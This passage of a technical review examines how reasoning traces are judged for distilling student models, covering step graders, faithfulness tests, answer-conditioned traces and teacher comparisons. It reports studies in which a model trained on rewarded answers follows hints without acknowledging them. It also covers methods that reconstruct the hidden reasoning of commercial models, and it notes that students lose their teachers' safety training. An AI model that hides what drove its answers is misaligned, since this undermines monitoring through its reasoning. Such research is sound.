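| 4B | Chosen by CaSE | 18.89 | 36.67 | 42.22 |
| 8B | s1K | 18.89 | 40.00 | 47.78 |
| 8B | Chosen by CaSE | 24.44 | 41.11 | 45.56 |
| 32B | s1K | 30.00 | 46.67 | 46.67 |
| 32B | Chosen by CaSE | 36.67 | 53.33 | 60.00 |

All three students gave more correct answers after training on the CaSE set, and Do and colleagues report gains on two other benchmarks. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gaps are less than one problem for the smallest student and two for the largest. Requiring every step to pass also favours traces with few steps, so the two sets may differ in length and difficulty as well as in the quality of their steps.

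The scores for coherence and relevance are weaker evidence, because CaSE both selected the training data and graded the students' outputs. A student that picks up a style CaSE rates highly will score higher whether or not it reasons better. Even with this advantage, the 8B student's relevance score fell.

Other step graders did worse at the same task. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) had four existing process reward models each choose 1,000 traces from the s1K pool, which they put at 59,000, and trained a 14-billion-parameter student on each selection. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest grader's selection gave the highest score of the four, 77.0%, and Math-Shepherd's gave the lowest, 67.8%. Training on a random selection gave 68.4%, and training on s1K gave 78.8%.

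Zou and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a model's thinking and its final write-up. Existing graders had been trained on tidy solutions, while the thinking part of a trace branches, doubles back and revises earlier assumptions. When the largest grader scored only the final write-ups, the student's result rose from 77.0% to 77.8%.

They then trained a grader for the thinking part. It rewards steps that resemble the final write-up, that GPT-4o judges sound, and that fit the previous step. It also rewards a trace if another model can solve the problem by following its general strategy. The student trained on this grader's selection scored 84.8%, six points above s1K. The strategy signal seems to matter, though the test had only 15 AIME 2025 problems. The student solved one (6.7%) with a low weight on that signal and five (33.3%) with the weight used for the 84.8% result. The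 result supports judging traces by more than their final answers, but much of the benefit may come from a trace's usefulness rather than its validity.

Results from different teams are hard to compare. On AIME 2024, Zou and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student scored 33.3% after training on s1K, while Do and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student scored 30.0%. Differences in set-up can evidently matter about as much as the choice of traces.

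A broader survey, *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026), measured coherence by how often consecutive steps contradict each other, for seven models on four benchmarks. Across the 28 combinations, this measure had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Freedom from contradiction is a weak requirement, which the course-counting trace would meet, and a comparison between models gives little evidence about which traces would teach a given student. The result does show that a model can write smoothly connected steps without being right more often.

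### Sound steps that do not help and mistakes that might

A step can be true, follow from the earlier ones and still contribute nothing. In the course problem, a trace could include the correct fact that six courses have 15 possible pairs and never use it. That step would still get a full validity score. ReasonEval's redundancy score is meant to catch such cases, but Xia and colleagues found redundant steps harder to detect than invalid ones. They also note that their grader marked down one family of models for restating the problem before solving it. Only a training run could show whether restating the problem is wasteful or helps a student to read the question correctly.

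Conversely, a trace that contains mistakes may still be useful for training. Suppose a trace counts the courses as 3 + 3 + 3, then points out that the cases overlap and starts again with three separate cases. A student could learn from it to check for double counting, which a flawless solution would not demonstrate. But because the false steps remain in the text, the whole trace would be rejected if it were judged by its lowest step score or the product of its step scores. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures were not designed for such traces, and that these measures rate an error low on both validity and usefulness even if the model later corrects it.

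CaSE handles part of this problem. Its grader is not shown later steps, so a sensible approach should not lose marks for failing later, and a correction can be recognised as a reasonable response to the mistake before it. But a plainly false step still fails, and Do and colleagues excluded any trace with a failed step from the 1,000 they selected. Fan and colleagues blamed their answer filter's poor results on the loss of long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. Requiring every step to be sound would remove still more of these attempts, including those that recover from a false start and reach the right answer.

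## The view that a trace must show how the answer was reached

Supporters of a third view want a trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Answer filters and step graders don't check for this because they judge only the text of a trace. A faithful trace records the reasoning that led to the answer, which a student model might be able to follow on new problems. An unfaithful one may teach the student only how to make an answer look justified.

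### Faithful errors and unfaithful proofs

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, adds the two and answers 398. If the model did compute its answer this way, the trace is faithful, but one step is invalid because 17 × 4 is 68.

Suppose the prompt includes a note saying that a professor guessed 408. The model takes 408 from the note and writes 340 + 68 = 408 to justify it. Every step is valid, but the trace is unfaithful, because the model would have answered 418 if the note had said 418. A reader can't see the copying in the text, so researchers detect it by changing something in the prompt or the trace and observing how the model responds.

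### Testing whether a model uses its trace

One common test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that favours some answer.
3. Keep the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

Jia and colleagues ran this test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and had four frontier models judge the traces. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

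They also found that rewarding final answers can encourage a model to copy answers without saying so. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. A filter that checks only final answers would keep every trace in which the model followed a correct hint without mentioning it. The test's main weakness is that it detects only the shortcut the experimenter planted.

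A more general approach is to cut or alter the trace. An experimenter can stop it partway and make the model answer, delete a step, or insert a mistake and let the model continue. In the multiplication example, changing 68 to 78 should produce 418 if the model adds the two parts. If the answer stays at 408, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

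In May 2026, Jia and colleagues proposed measures that do not depend on a particular hint or edit. They treat reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt *P* through the trace *C* to the answer *A*, and ask whether any information bypasses the trace. The table applies three of their measures to the trace with the copied 408.

| Property | What it asks | Measure | Copied 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
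| Sufficiency | Does the trace settle the answer? | $H_q(A \mid C)$, which should be low | Passes |
| Completeness | Does the prompt add nothing beyond the trace? | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P,C) \parallel p(A \mid C))$, which should be low | Passes |
| Necessity | Does the answer depend on the trace? | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P,C) \parallel p(A \mid P))$, which should be high | Fails |

*H* is the uncertainty that a separate model *q* has about the answer after reading the trace. The other two measures compare the model's answer probabilities, *p*, before and after the experimenter blocks its access to the prompt or the trace. The copied trace is sufficient because anyone can read 408 off it, and the prompt adds nothing. But the model would still answer 408 without the trace, because the note is in the prompt.

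When Jia and colleagues compared the two models from the hint test, the necessity measure ranked them in the wrong order. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace's tokens, ranked them correctly. Comparing only two models gives little reason to trust either measure.

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests a different property, which it calls "intra-chain faithfulness". This is whether later steps depend properly on earlier ones, which is closer to coherence and validity. The method splits a trace after each step and has a model write an alternative continuation containing a deliberate error. The model then chooses between the two continuations. The faithfulness score, $\mathcal{F}$, is the share of comparisons in which it chooses the original. A second score, $\mathcal{C}$, estimates the model's confidence that the trace leads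 to the correct answer, and the overall score is $\mathcal{F} \times \mathcal{C}$.

In one example, a right triangle has its right angle at E, with EF = 7 and sin D = 0.7. In the original trace, the hypotenuse DF is 10, so DE is √51. A damaged continuation uses DE as the hypotenuse and gives 10 as the answer. A four-step trace can be split in three places, and testing two kinds of error at each gives six comparisons for the original to win. If it wins five, $\mathcal{F}$ = 0.83, and with $\mathcal{C}$ = 0.9 the overall score is 0.75.

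The method can help choose among answers. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.6% on 500 competition problems, though accuracy fell slightly on grade-school problems, from 92.4% to 91.8%. But it cannot detect that the 408 was copied, because the sound calculation should beat any damaged version of itself, however the model found the answer.

### What a reader can know about a model's computation

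People who label traces by hand also cannot observe the model's computation. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces that four models had written on logic, mathematics, biology and general factual questions. The experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They labelled the traces separately, discussed their disagreements and discarded the traces on which they still disagreed. Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance, but the discussion and the discarding both raise that figure.

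By these labels, 185 of the 790 traces with right answers were unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers were faithful. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. But the labels mix faithfulness with the quality of the reasoning. About 58% of the unfaithful traces were labeled that way for gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, so a trace that accurately reports bad reasoning could receive the same label.

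Shen and colleagues then compared automatic tests with the labels using F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector. On logic traces by a Llama model, a model grader that read the whole trace scored 77.7, while a test that inserted mistakes scored 47.9. On the same model's mathematics traces, where each step tends to matter to the answer, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 67.8 and 66.7.

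They conclude that model graders detect unfaithfulness best. But the graders and the experts judged the same text by similar criteria, whereas inserting a mistake tests the model's behaviour. Where the results differ, the labels may be wrong. A reader can tell that a trace fails to support its answer, but needs an experiment to find out whether the model used the trace. Experiments can also mislead, as the necessity measure shows.

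### What happens to faithfulness in training

Faithfulness is a relation between a trace and the model that wrote it, so a student that imitates a faithful trace does not automatically produce faithful traces itself. Suppose a teacher actually multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 340 and 68, as its trace shows. A student trained on that trace can lower its loss by learning to do the addition or by memorising that the answer to this problem is 408. If it memorises the answer, it may copy the teacher's steps word for word without using them to reach 408, which would make its own trace unfaithful.

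A model's reasoning can become less accurate and still be relevant to its answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines a student model distilled on four-option medical questions. After training, the student answered more questions correctly, but the rate of factual errors in its steps rose. To test whether it chose an option first and justified it afterwards, the researchers cut its traces at successive points and measured the probability of each option. The results ruled out the idea that the traces were merely justifications added after the choice.

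Even so, how a trace was produced could affect what a student learns if the writer used information that the student will not have. The clearest case is an answer-conditioned trace, whose writer saw the answer and was told to reason towards it. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, gave their model the answer as a hint.

### The same problems with the answer shown or hidden

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of this practice. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote traces for a set of mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept one correct trace per prompt for each of the 935 problems that the model solved both ways. They then fine-tuned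 a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces with identical settings, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

| Test | Answer shown | Answer hidden | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 90.5 | 95.4 | 4.9 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 78.9 | 95.1 | 16.2 |
| Graduate science (Minerva) | 38.5 | 48.7 | 10.2 |
| Olympiad-level problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) | 44.4 | 71.7 | 27.2 |

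The columns show the students' accuracy, and the penalty is the difference between the unrounded values. An answer filter cannot explain the penalty, because every trace in both sets has the right answer. Within MATH-500, the penalty was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels.

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before training. Training on traces written with the answer hidden did not measurably improve that score, and training on traces written with the answer shown lowered it considerably. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 79.6, and training on its own traces raised its score to 89.7 when they were written with the answer hidden and to 82.4 when they were written with the answer shown.

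The damaged student gave no answer within the token limit on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems that both finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer traces than the other student, even though it was trained on shorter ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had never learned to work towards an unknown answer, and so kept writing without settling on one.

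### The answer-first rate

To measure how an answer-conditioned trace differs, Lee and colleagues recorded where the correct answer first appears. Let pos(*c*) be that position as a fraction of the length of trace *c*. The answer-first rate of a set *C* is the share of traces that state the answer in their first fifth:

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

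Suppose the answer first appears 4%, 12%, 35%, 60% and 95% of the way through five traces. Two of the five state it before the 20% mark, so the rate of early answers is 40%. In the experiment, the rate was 47.4% when the model was shown the answer and 26.6% when the answer was hidden. A model that does not know the answer can still state it early, either by guessing well or because the answer is a small number, such as 3, that happens to turn up in the working.

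The student models learned the same behavior. On MATH-500, where neither student was given the answer, the rate was 48.7% for the student trained on answer-conditioned traces and 36.5% for the other. The difference is smaller if position is counted in characters from the start, because the first student's traces are longer.

Across eight models from four families, the models whose rate rose most when they were shown the answer also tended to have the largest penalties, with a correlation of 0.96. The penalties ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. A developer could therefore measure the rate on a small sample before training anything, although the evidence covers only eight models, six of which had a single training run.

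The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which might have mattered by itself. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each trace written without the answer to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct final answer. The student trained on these scored 95.0, so length was not the problem.

Next, they kept the answer visible but changed the instruction. Asking the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end cut the penalty from 16.2 to 4.3 points. Two more neutral instructions cut it to 1.3 and 0.7. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to reach the answer rather than from showing it the answer.

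They also divided the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. The early group's student scored 64.2 on MATH-500 and the late group's 86.2. The groups might have contained different kinds of problem, so they trained two more students on the traces written without the answer for the same problems. Those scored 94.0 and 94.8. The difference attributable to the answer-conditioned traces is then

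$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2$$

It averaged 16.9 points over three training runs. Stating the answer early accounts for much of the damage, but the group that stated it late still scored 8.6 points below its control.

In the most revealing experiment, Lee and colleagues deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 early traces. That line was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the trace. Deleting it raised the student's score from 64.2 to 88.8, which closed 83% of the gap to its control.

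### Where the harm appears

The penalty also appears when a model learns from another model's traces. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 points when the traces came from an Nvidia model and 10.2 when they came from a GLM model. A smaller Qwen student lost 6.9 points on average, but its three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2. In programming, where the model saw a reference solution, the student's pass rate was about nine percentage points lower.

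Lee and colleagues also followed the original use of hints, showing the model the answer only for problems it had failed. Adding the resulting traces to the successful ones lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2, even though they covered new and presumably harder problems.

Multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science showed no clear harm. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 40.2 and the other student scored 37.6. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they scored 54.0 and 54.8. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which involve choosing among options and need little derivation. However, both students had trained on mathematics, so these scores reflect how a habit learned there carries over to another kind of test.

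Training on multiple-choice questions can give a different result. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained three small students on questions with up to ten options. Having the teacher explain a given answer to every question made the students worse. Goncharov and colleagues preferred to let the teacher answer first and correct only its wrong traces, but this helped only slightly. With a long reasoning limit, the students' average accuracy was 52.5% with corrections and 51.6% without them. With a shorter limit, the two averages were about the same.

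### Hiding the answer does not remove its influence

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer seems an obvious remedy for the damage an early answer does. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this remedy. In reverse generation, a model receives a question and a finished answer and writes the reasoning between them. Developers use it when they have good answers but no worked solutions.

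They measured the answer's influence in three ways. Lexical anchoring counts words from the answer that reappear in the trace. Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the trace. Trajectory anchoring measures how far seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token. For a trace of *T* tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t - h_t^{\text{seen}}\right)$$

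Here $h_t$ is the uncertainty about token *t* when the model has only the question and the earlier part of the trace, and $h_t^{\text{seen}}$ is the uncertainty when it also has the answer. If the uncertainty at a token is 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.9 bits with it, that token contributes 0.3 bits. A trace can have high trajectory anchoring even if it contains none of the answer's words.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly lowered lexical anchoring, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the scale Peng and colleagues use, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to a person who is told not to think of a white bear and has to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. The comparison is suggestive, but a change in next-token uncertainty does not show that the model was monitoring itself.

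Their own method has the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and checking, and then expand it into a trace. This lowered trajectory anchoring to 33.3, even though the model could see the answer throughout.

Peng and colleagues trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on traces for questions from a chatbot comparison site. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0 to 33.3 with ordinary reverse generation, 35.0 with the instruction to hide the answer, and 40.0 with outlines. They blame part of the drop on the lack of competition mathematics in the data. The writers of all these traces could see the answer, so we can't tell from these scores whether withholding the answer from them would have reduced the drop.

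The instruction to hide the answer also closely resembles the one that removed most of the penalty in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The two studies differ in subject and in baseline. Peng and colleagues compared the instruction with a neutral request for reasoning that connects question and answer. Trajectory anchoring may also be a poor guide to what students learn. Besides AIME, Peng and colleagues report five tests for the Qwen3-8B student. It did slightly better with the instruction on four of them, including GPQA-Diamond, and worse on the fifth, a test of multi-turn conversation.

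Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, tested directly whether a model that sees an answer relies on it. They replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one, and the teacher reached that wrong answer on 26 of 44 science questions (59.1%) and 25 of 40 biology questions (62.5%). A teacher that is right 60% of the time on four-option questions would pick a given wrong option about 13% of the time by chance. The samples are small and include no mathematics.

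The same work shows that such teachers do not always do harm. In one comparison, the student model Phi-4-mini wrote its own solutions and was trained to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that could see the answer. Its mathematics score rose from 55.2 to 62.0, matching the best result in the comparison.

### Faithfulness or practice at searching

These results could mean that unfaithful traces make bad training data. They also fit a narrower explanation, which Lee and colleagues favour. At test time, a student has to search for an answer it does not know, so it needs to learn from examples of such a search.

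Deleting the line removed most of the harm, which supports the narrower explanation. The model had still produced the rest of the trace with the answer in view and instructions to reach it. If anything, the deletion made the trace less faithful, because it no longer showed that the model had the answer from the start. The Phi-4-mini result also fits this explanation, since that student was trained on its own attempts.

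A faithful trace can also be useless to a student. A model given the professor's note could accurately write that it took 408 from the note and did no multiplication. A student without the note would learn nothing from that trace about how to multiply 17 by 24.

Recent methods try to make the teacher reason from the problem even when an answer is available. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) has the teacher derive each step from the problem before comparing it with a candidate answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses a prompt for repairing wrong traces that describes the supplied answer as "a checking hint, not evidence" and forbids the teacher to mention it. The resulting trace therefore leaves out part of how it was produced, which is a fault if the aim is faithfulness but sensible if the aim is to give the student steps it can repeat.

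Faithfulness may still matter for other reasons, such as monitoring a student model through its reasoning. It is unclear whether it also improves accuracy, because none of these experiments varied faithfulness alone. To test this directly, researchers could collect traces from a model that had not been given the answer, then alter a step in each trace to see whether the model's answer changed. They could then train one student on traces that had influenced the answer and another on traces that had not, matching the two sets for difficulty, length and validity.

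## The view that a stronger teacher sets the standard

Some developers judge reasoning traces by how close they come to a stronger model's. A model that solves more problems than the student probably writes steps that the student lacks, and nobody has to define what makes a step good. A developer can match a trace against the teacher's solution, ask a grader to choose between the two, or train one student on each. With any of these methods, the developer can mistake something else for quality.

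### Matching a trace against the teacher's solution

The simplest comparison lists the key steps of a reference solution, which can be the teacher's, and counts how many of them a trace contains. In *THINK-Bench* (2025), a grader checks each reference step in turn and counts it as matched if the trace expresses the same idea, even in other words. *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for models that reason about images, reports the share of key steps matched as recall and scores the accuracy of the trace's own steps separately.

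This standard can misjudge reasoning because many problems have several valid solutions. Suppose the teacher solves the course-counting problem by subtraction, with three key steps (10 combinations, 1 without mathematics, 9 left). A sound solution by cases matches only the 9, so its recall is one third. The flawed trace that counts three choices three times also matches only the 9 and gets the same score. If the teacher instead counts by cases (3, 3, 3 and a total of 9), the flawed trace matches at least two of the four steps, while a sound solution by subtraction matches one.

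*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports the same problem in science and mathematics questions with images, where a correct solution could score low against one particular reference. It therefore supplies several reference solutions and credits a trace for matching any of them. *MME-CoT* similarly scores a trace against the reference solution it matches best. Multiple references help only when the trace follows a method that someone has written down.

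Measures of shared wording also depend on length. Token-overlap F1 combines the fraction of the trace's tokens that appear in the teacher's text with the fraction of the teacher's tokens that appear in the trace. If a trace is a quarter as long as the teacher's and all of its tokens appear in the teacher's text, those fractions are 1 and 0.25, and F1 is only 0.40.

### Asking a grader to choose

A grader can compare two traces without a list of steps. *The Weakest Link* (2026) gives the grader two solutions with correct answers and asks it to compare their clarity, rigour, explanation and completeness. This removes answer correctness from the comparison, but a tidy trace may still beat a sounder one because several criteria reward presentation.

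The order of the two texts can also affect the grader's verdict. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* therefore has the grader judge each pair in both orders and treats the traces as equivalent if its preference changes. Swapping the order does not control for style, and the paper prompts the grader to judge style by choosing the trace that flows more smoothly with less unnecessary repetition. A grader may also favour text from models related to itself.

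In another version of the design, the grader sees the teacher's trace and picks which of two candidates is closer to it. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a small model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a final response. For each mathematics problem, they made one reconstruction from the teacher's response and another from a different model's response with the same answer. They counted a tie as half a win when calculating the win rate.

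Reconstructions from the teacher's own response won 57% to 65% of comparisons across five model families, where 50% would mean no preference. A final response therefore contains some information about how its author writes out reasoning. But the grader considered phrasing and notation as well as strategy, so style may explain the result as much as method does.

### Training a student on each set

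The most direct test trains copies of one student on the candidate traces and on the teacher's traces, with the same problems and settings. A useful summary is the share of the teacher's gain recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{candidate} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}$$

Suppose a student scores 40 before training, 52 after training on the candidate data and 55 after training on the teacher's data. The candidate data raised the score by 12 points, which is 80% of the 15-point gain from the teacher's data.

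Real scores show where the ratio fails. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write the missing reasoning between a question and another model's answer, a method they call Trace Inversion. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1 because its real traces are available for comparison. The table gives results for traces that a model reconstructed from R1's answers and short summaries after learning from a much weaker reasoner. JEEBench contains questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. The last column applies the formula to the paper's scores.

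| Student and test | Before training | Reconstructed traces | R1's traces | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 36.3 | 43.7 | 52% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 42.1 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 46% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 60% |
| Llama, LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 130% |

The first two shares are informative. On MATH-500, R1's traces improved the Qwen student by only one point, or five problems, which is too small a gain to make the 60% meaningful. Training on another set of reconstructions gave a score of 74.4 on the same test, a share of 320%. On LiveCodeBench, R1's traces and the reconstructions both made the Llama student worse, and the share is above 100% because the reconstructions lowered its score more. The share should be quoted only alongside the three scores used to calculate it, and only when the teacher's gain is clearly larger than the noise.

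The share recovered also depends on the choice of base. A Qwen student trained on R1's answers without any reasoning scored 21.6 on JEEBench. Using that score as the base raises the share recovered from 52% to 67%. This base is better for judging what the reasoning adds, because students trained on traces also see the answers.

Even when training is matched, traces from different teachers still differ. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) had three teachers answer the same 1.89 million queries, repeating each query until the response passed an automatic check. This avoided a common confound, in which the stronger teacher's set also contains harder problems because that teacher solved more of them. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.2% on AIME 2025 when trained on traces from AM-Thinking-v1, 62.2% with those from Qwen3-235B-A22B and 52.8% with those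 from DeepSeek-R1.

The winning teacher was the team's own model. On mathematics, it wrote more very short and very long solutions than the other two teachers. Its text was also more predictable to a separate language model. Any of these differences could have helped the student.

### What only the teacher would have written

The basic case for this view is that students often learn more from stronger models. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that capable students generally did better with stronger teachers, though no teacher was best for every student. But *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that neither a teacher's size nor its own accuracy reliably predicted how much students improved.

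More specific support comes from Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, who traced sentences in a trained student's output back to their likely source:

1. Let the trained student answer new problems, and split its traces into sentences.
2. Have the teacher, the original student and the trained student each assign a probability to every sentence in its context.
3. Attribute a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does.

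A sentence's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long sentences from scoring low just for being long. If the teacher gives the tokens of a two-token sentence probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the teacher's score for the sentence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the original student gives the same tokens 0.5 and 0.08, the student's score is 0.2. The difference of 0.4 would mark this as a teacher sentence.

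Trained students produced teacher-like sentences on new problems, especially near the start, where the students often analysed the question or planned the solution. In two distilled models, such sentences were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. This correlation doesn't show that the sentences improved the answers, because easier problems might lead to both more teacher-like openings and more correct answers.

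Liu and colleagues therefore turned the finding into a rule for choosing data. When one teacher had written several traces for a question, they counted the sentences in each trace to which the teacher assigned a probability at least 0.1 higher than the untrained student did, and kept the trace with the highest count. Across four combinations of teacher, student and data set, the rule raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over random choice. On science data, it also raised the student's GPQA-Diamond score from 39.9 to 42.9.

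The rule counts teacher sentences instead of measuring their share of the trace, so it favours long traces. In the combination with the largest gain, random choice averaged 56.2 and the rule 58.7, but picking the longest trace appears to have reached 57.9. Length could therefore account for about two thirds of the benefit. The experiment supports learning what is distinctive about a teacher, but because it compares traces by the same teacher, it doesn't test whether a stronger teacher would be better.

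The quality of a single teacher's traces does not have to limit the student either. *CoT-Evo* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) took traces from several models and repeatedly merged and revised them, scoring each version on its answer, length and use of knowledge. On a test of correcting errors in biology protocols, a student with 7 billion parameters reached 67.5% accuracy when trained on the resulting traces, compared with 59.3% when trained on one teacher's traces. The best of the models that supplied the traces scored 62.9%. The process had access to correct answers and extra background knowledge, so the improvement does not come from merging alone.

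### The same answers with different reasoning

If the teacher's reasoning sets the standard, replacing it with a weaker model's reasoning should make the training data worse. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) tested this by keeping a teacher's answers and changing which model wrote the reasoning.

Wang first trained a generator from the Qwen family on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. It learned to restore each conversation's deleted reasoning from the remaining text, including the answer. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two then trained against each other for five rounds. The generator takes an answer from another company's model and writes Qwen-style reasoning that leads to it.

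The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and all the sets used the same prompts, taken from sessions in which Anthropic's Fable 5 worked as a coding agent. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short programming tasks, and the table gives the percentage the student solved at the end of training.

| Who wrote the reasoning | Who wrote the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
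|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Wang's generator | Fable 5 | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.15 | 60.05 |

With Fable 5's answers held fixed, the student trained on the generated reasoning scored higher than the one trained on Fable 5's own reasoning, by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ difference is six of 164 tasks, from one training run each. That is small compared with the swings within a run, since the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66.46 to 33.54 between two checkpoints and then recovered. The MBPP+ result is firmer because the student trained on the generated reasoning led at all five checkpoints, by 2 to 15 points.

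It is also unclear what the Fable 5 set contains. Wang describes the text as Fable 5's real reasoning but says elsewhere that no provider supplies real reasoning. If the set contains summaries, the comparison is between summaries and full traces. Wang also offers a service that sells generated traces, which is a reason for someone independent to repeat the comparison.

Wang concludes from the poor Qwen3.8-Max result that the teacher's capability limits how well the student can perform. But that comparison changes both the answers and the reasoning, and the student's performance was unstable, with its MBPP+ score dropping from 52.12 to 14.29 between checkpoints. Wang also reports no score for the student before training, so readers cannot calculate what share of any teacher's gain the generated traces recovered.

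### How far answer format explains the lowest scores

Scores of 3.66 and 6.61 are low enough to suggest a problem with the form of the output. Programming tests run the code in a response, so a student fails if it never stops reasoning or formats its code in a way the test cannot read.

In Wang's experiment, one student's early score was a poor guide to what it could learn from the data. This student, trained on the generator's reasoning and GPT-6.1-SOL's answers, solved one HumanEval+ task (0.61%) at the first checkpoint, while the Trace Inversion student, trained on the same answers, scored 7.93%. Yet the first student finished at 59.15%. Wang suggests that it needed time to adapt to an unfamiliar style of answer.

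Other experiments show how large a format effect can be. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reasoning from only the code examples in a training set, a Llama student's HumanEval+ score rose from 20.7 to 51.2. In *Stepwise-Querying*, students trained with Trace Inversion scored between 84.4 and 91.0 on the original HumanEval, above their scores of 72.1 and 82.1 before training, so Trace Inversion does not always harm a student's programming. Those students were instruction-tuned and had probably already learned how to present an answer.

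Format cannot be the whole explanation, because the two students trained on GPT-6.1-SOL's answers ended more than 50 points apart on both tests. The Trace Inversion student had reached 21.95 and 42.59 before its final collapse, and Wang saw increasing loops and repetition in its responses. The reasoning text may well have caused the loops. But a student stuck in a loop also fails to deliver code, so the difference in programming skill may be smaller than the gap in scores. Wang does not report how many responses contained runnable code, which would show how much of the gap came from missing code rather than weaker programming.

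### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

Comparing reasoning with a teacher's requires the teacher's trace, but many providers of commercial models return only an answer and a short summary, to prevent competitors from copying their models' abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that full traces can also expose private information or confidential instructions. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) adds that student models often lose the safety training of the models they copy.

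A summary of a teacher's reasoning can be a poor substitute for the full trace. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and it scored 68.4% on MATH-500. Adding the model's reasoning summaries lowered the score to 19.8%, while using reconstructed traces raised it to 76.0%. This gain doesn't show that the student acquired GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning, because the model that reconstructed the traces had learned from R1, which is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini. Training directly on R1's traces gave 72.2% on MATH-500, and on JEEBench the R1 traces and the reconstructed traces both gave 43.7%.

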